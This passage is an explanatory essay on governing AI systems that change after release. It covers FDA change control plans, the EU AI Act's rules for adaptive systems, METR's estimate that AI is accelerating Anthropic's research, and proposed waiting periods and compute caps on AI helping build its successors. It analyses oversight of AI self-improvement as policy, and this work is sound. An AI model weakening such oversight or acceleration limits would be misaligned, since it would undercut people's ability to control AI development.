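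### Change control plans

The discussion paper proposed letting manufacturers submit a "predetermined change control plan" with their first application. One part of the plan would describe what the algorithm might become, which the FDA called a "region of potential changes" around the original device. The other would describe, step by step, the data and procedures the manufacturer would use to make each change and check that the device was still safe and effective.

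The FDA considered three kinds of change: better performance at the same job, new inputs (such as scans from another company's machine), and a somewhat different intended use (such as treating a new group of patients). If a change stayed within the approved plan, the manufacturer would only have to record it. If the manufacturer wanted to revise the plan but keep the same intended use, the FDA might do a shorter, focused review.

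Some changes would be too large for any plan. For example, a program that helps manage scar healing from skin images could not use its plan to start diagnosing melanoma, because a mistake would be far more dangerous.

The FDA warned in 2019 that it might need new legal powers to do this. Congress provided them in December 2022 in the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, which lets the FDA approve change control plans for medical devices with or without AI. The FDA issued draft guidance on AI devices in April 2023 and a final version in December 2024, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance for AI-Enabled Device Software* (2024). Yoo (2025) dates the current version to 18 August 2025.

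Under a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer can make changes the FDA has authorised in advance without submitting a new marketing application (Ropes & Gray, 2024). Baumhardt's *Small Change* (2025) notes that the final guidance on these plans hardly altered the draft's list of suitable changes but extended it from machine learning to all AI-enabled software. A rule-based program like XCON could presumably have a plan too.

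A plan now has three parts, according to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan for AI-enabled device software*: the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change and how the changes might affect one another. XCON's maintainers learned the importance of such interactions when a new rule stopped old ones from firing.

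The FDA accepted a plan of this kind before Congress acted. In February 2020, it authorised Caption Guidance, a program that tells a nurse or doctor how to move an ultrasound probe to get usable pictures of the heart. The FDA's regulation for this type of device requires a protocol for future changes, which must identify how large a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness and give the measures, pass marks and methods for testing smaller changes. The manufacturer could therefore improve the program's advice on moving the probe, but had to judge each new version by criteria it had already shown the FDA.

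### What a plan lets people predict

The 2019 paper describes a hypothetical program for intensive care units that monitors patients' heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Suppose the current version catches 90% of these episodes and causes 20 false alarms a day. Its plan lets the manufacturer retrain it on new patients, using the same three signals. A new version can replace the old one only if, on a set of cases kept out of training, it causes fewer false alarms and still catches at least 90% of episodes. The manufacturer then develops three new versions:

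| Version | What changed | Episodes caught | False alarms a day | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Retrained on more patients | 92% | 12 | The manufacturer releases it and records the change |
| B | Retrained on more patients | 87% | 5 | It fails the test, so the plan doesn't permit its release |
| C | Also uses a breathing sensor | 95% | 8 | The plan doesn't cover new sensors, so the manufacturer has to go back to the FDA |

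Someone who had read the plan could have predicted all three results without knowing how the program would change internally. The plan fixes the range of permitted changes and the acceptance test. The manufacturer can't loosen either without the FDA's agreement, so both belong to the protected core, like the pump controller's valve test.

The plan doesn't show which patients the next version will miss. Out of 1,000 episodes, the current version misses 100 and version A misses 80. All 80 could be episodes that the current version catches. A hospital that switched to version A would have a better alarm on average, but it might miss cases that its staff had learned to rely on the alarm to catch.

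A plan must also specify which earlier version each update is compared with. Suppose an update passes if the share of episodes it detects is no more than one percentage point below the previous version's. Ten updates could then each pass and together lower that share from 90% to 80%. Comparing every update with the original version prevents this.

Test cases may also differ from future patients. The FDA therefore proposed in 2019 that manufacturers monitor how their devices perform in use, report regularly on updates, and tell users how performance has changed. People could then check whether the plan's predictions were right.

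### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act defines an AI system partly as one that has some autonomy and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Because of the word "may", a system that never changes can still count as AI. The Act's stricter rules depend mainly on what a system is for, and many medical devices fall into the high-risk category.

A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements, before it goes on sale. It needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is either a change to its intended purpose or a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects whether the system meets the requirements.

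For systems that keep learning, the Act makes an exception similar to the FDA's. A change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The provider must also document how the system will continue to comply. In the example above, version A would probably need no new assessment if the provider had documented the retraining, while the breathing sensor in version C could require one. The Act leaves more of the detail to providers and technical standards than the FDA's guidance does, so it is harder to tell from the law alone what test a new version will face.

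The Act also requires providers of systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs, which it calls feedback loops. Suppose the intensive care program correctly sounds an alarm, a doctor treats the patient, and the patient stays stable. If the program learns from the record that this patient never became unstable, it may treat its correct alarm as a false one. After enough such cases, it could stop warning about the kind of patients it had been helping. A list of permitted changes can miss this problem because each retraining would follow the plan, and a test set built from the same records would contain the same mistake.

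The Act's definitions have applied since February 2025, but its high-risk rules do not yet apply to medical devices, so there is no record yet of how well the exception for planned changes works for them. The Act as passed set August 2027 as the starting date for these rules, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to August 2028.

### AI models that help build their successors

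Both sets of rules assume that a device has a stable purpose and that its manufacturer can describe its future changes. Neither assumption fits a general-purpose model that helps build a more capable one. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes delegating a growing share of AI development to its own models and reports that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Anthropic would call it recursive self-improvement if a system could design and develop its successor entirely by itself. Under Koch's rule about stating a system's boundary, a company made up of staff and models is modifying itself, although the model alone is not.

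METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team examined internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

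The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the researchers analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if they include other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

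If the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Suppose more computing power and better methods each used to contribute half of all progress. If computing power grows as before, better methods have to contribute three times as much as they did to double the total (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). If finding better methods depends equally on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments, tripling the output with the same computing power takes 3<sup>2</sup> = 9 times as much work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, used this kind of reasoning to estimate a speed-up of four to nine times at first, and perhaps ten times now that the easier improvements are gone. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about 12.

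Some forecasters had not expected this much acceleration. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Anthropic's safety policy depends on such forecasts. One of its thresholds applies when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, if AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed its early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected of future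 models, not what it had observed in current ones.

### A wait before using a new model for research

Later that month, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a legal limit on how quickly AI could speed up its own development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists this "speed limit" among five principles for legislation. The other four are risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and pacing AI development generally. A company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve future models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it.

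Anthropic also voluntarily adopted a shorter wait as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Anthropic may lengthen this period over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

A company can continue its research with its previous model while it waits to use the newest one, so the delay is usually shorter than the wait. Suppose producing the next model takes 90 days of research with the newest model, which speeds up research 1.5 times compared with the previous one. During a 60-day wait, the company uses the previous model to do work that would take 40 days with the newest. It then does the remaining 50 days of work with the newest model, so the next model arrives after 110 days instead of 90. Over six generations,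 a 60-day wait each time causes a total delay of 120 days, and a 14-day wait causes a total delay of about 28 days.

Two published calculations give results of a similar size. One is by Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, and the other by Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. Each entry in the table is the predicted delay in reaching a milestone:

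| Wait | AI as good as the best human AI researchers (Lifland) | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60 to 90 for Lifland) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

Both calculations use a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, so their agreement adds little evidence that either is right. Lifland's figures are medians with a wide spread, and he generously assumed that the longer wait would apply to every small improvement in a model. Still, the basic reason the delays are short is that the previous model is nearly as good, and that doesn't depend on the details of the forecast.

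Amodei argued earlier in the autumn that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. Gould and Bostock point out that the proposed waits would be much shorter than that.

### Objections to the waiting periods

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait for each generation of models absurdly short. He calculates that six more generations would give humanity only 84 extra days, even if all research stopped during each wait. He also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do the same. In his view, a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever others do.

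Amodei rejects a general pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. This is a stronger reason against stopping altogether than against waiting 60 days, which by these estimates would delay the main milestones by only a few months. It helps explain why he wants a law that would also bind his American competitors.

Other critics support waiting periods but prefer to limit computing power. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15% of companies' computing power from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration in AI progress by about a year. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate caps as about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because caps slow research immediately while waiting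 periods have more effect in the long run.

A California bill introduced in December 2026, SB 27, would make developers wait after a model's weights last changed before using it to automate research. If each change restarts the clock, a company can't keep a model learning and also use it to automate research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's sponsors, explain in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) that it would apply from April 2027 to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research. It would also cap the share of their computing power that goes to such research.

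Anthropic's voluntary rule is less definite, because it depends on Anthropic's own judgment of which models advance the frontier and which research aims to improve capabilities. A tool that finds bugs in training code, for example, could make training both safer and faster. Outsiders would find these judgments hard to predict.

### What a wait lets people predict

A waiting period sets the earliest date on which a new model can start work on its successor. It does not limit what the model may change or require the successor to pass a test. An equivalent rule for the pump controller would let it flip any row, including those where the valve is closed, as long as it waited 14 days first. An engineer would know that the pump was safe during those 14 days, but not whether it was safe afterwards.

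Amodei's other principles would add tests, and he would let the government block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. But these principles include nothing like the FDA's region of potential changes. Because an alarm program has an intended use, the FDA can reject it if it starts diagnosing cancer. A general-purpose model has no such limit on its use, and its developers want the next version to do things the present one can't.

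The value of a wait therefore depends on how people use the time. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland expects this to delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. But according to Amodei, the postponement let the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

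Fourteen days may be enough to run existing tests on a new model, but not to investigate a surprising result. METR's study of Anthropic took 11 weeks, though it addressed a broader question than whether a single model is safe to use. A study that long would fit within a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one.
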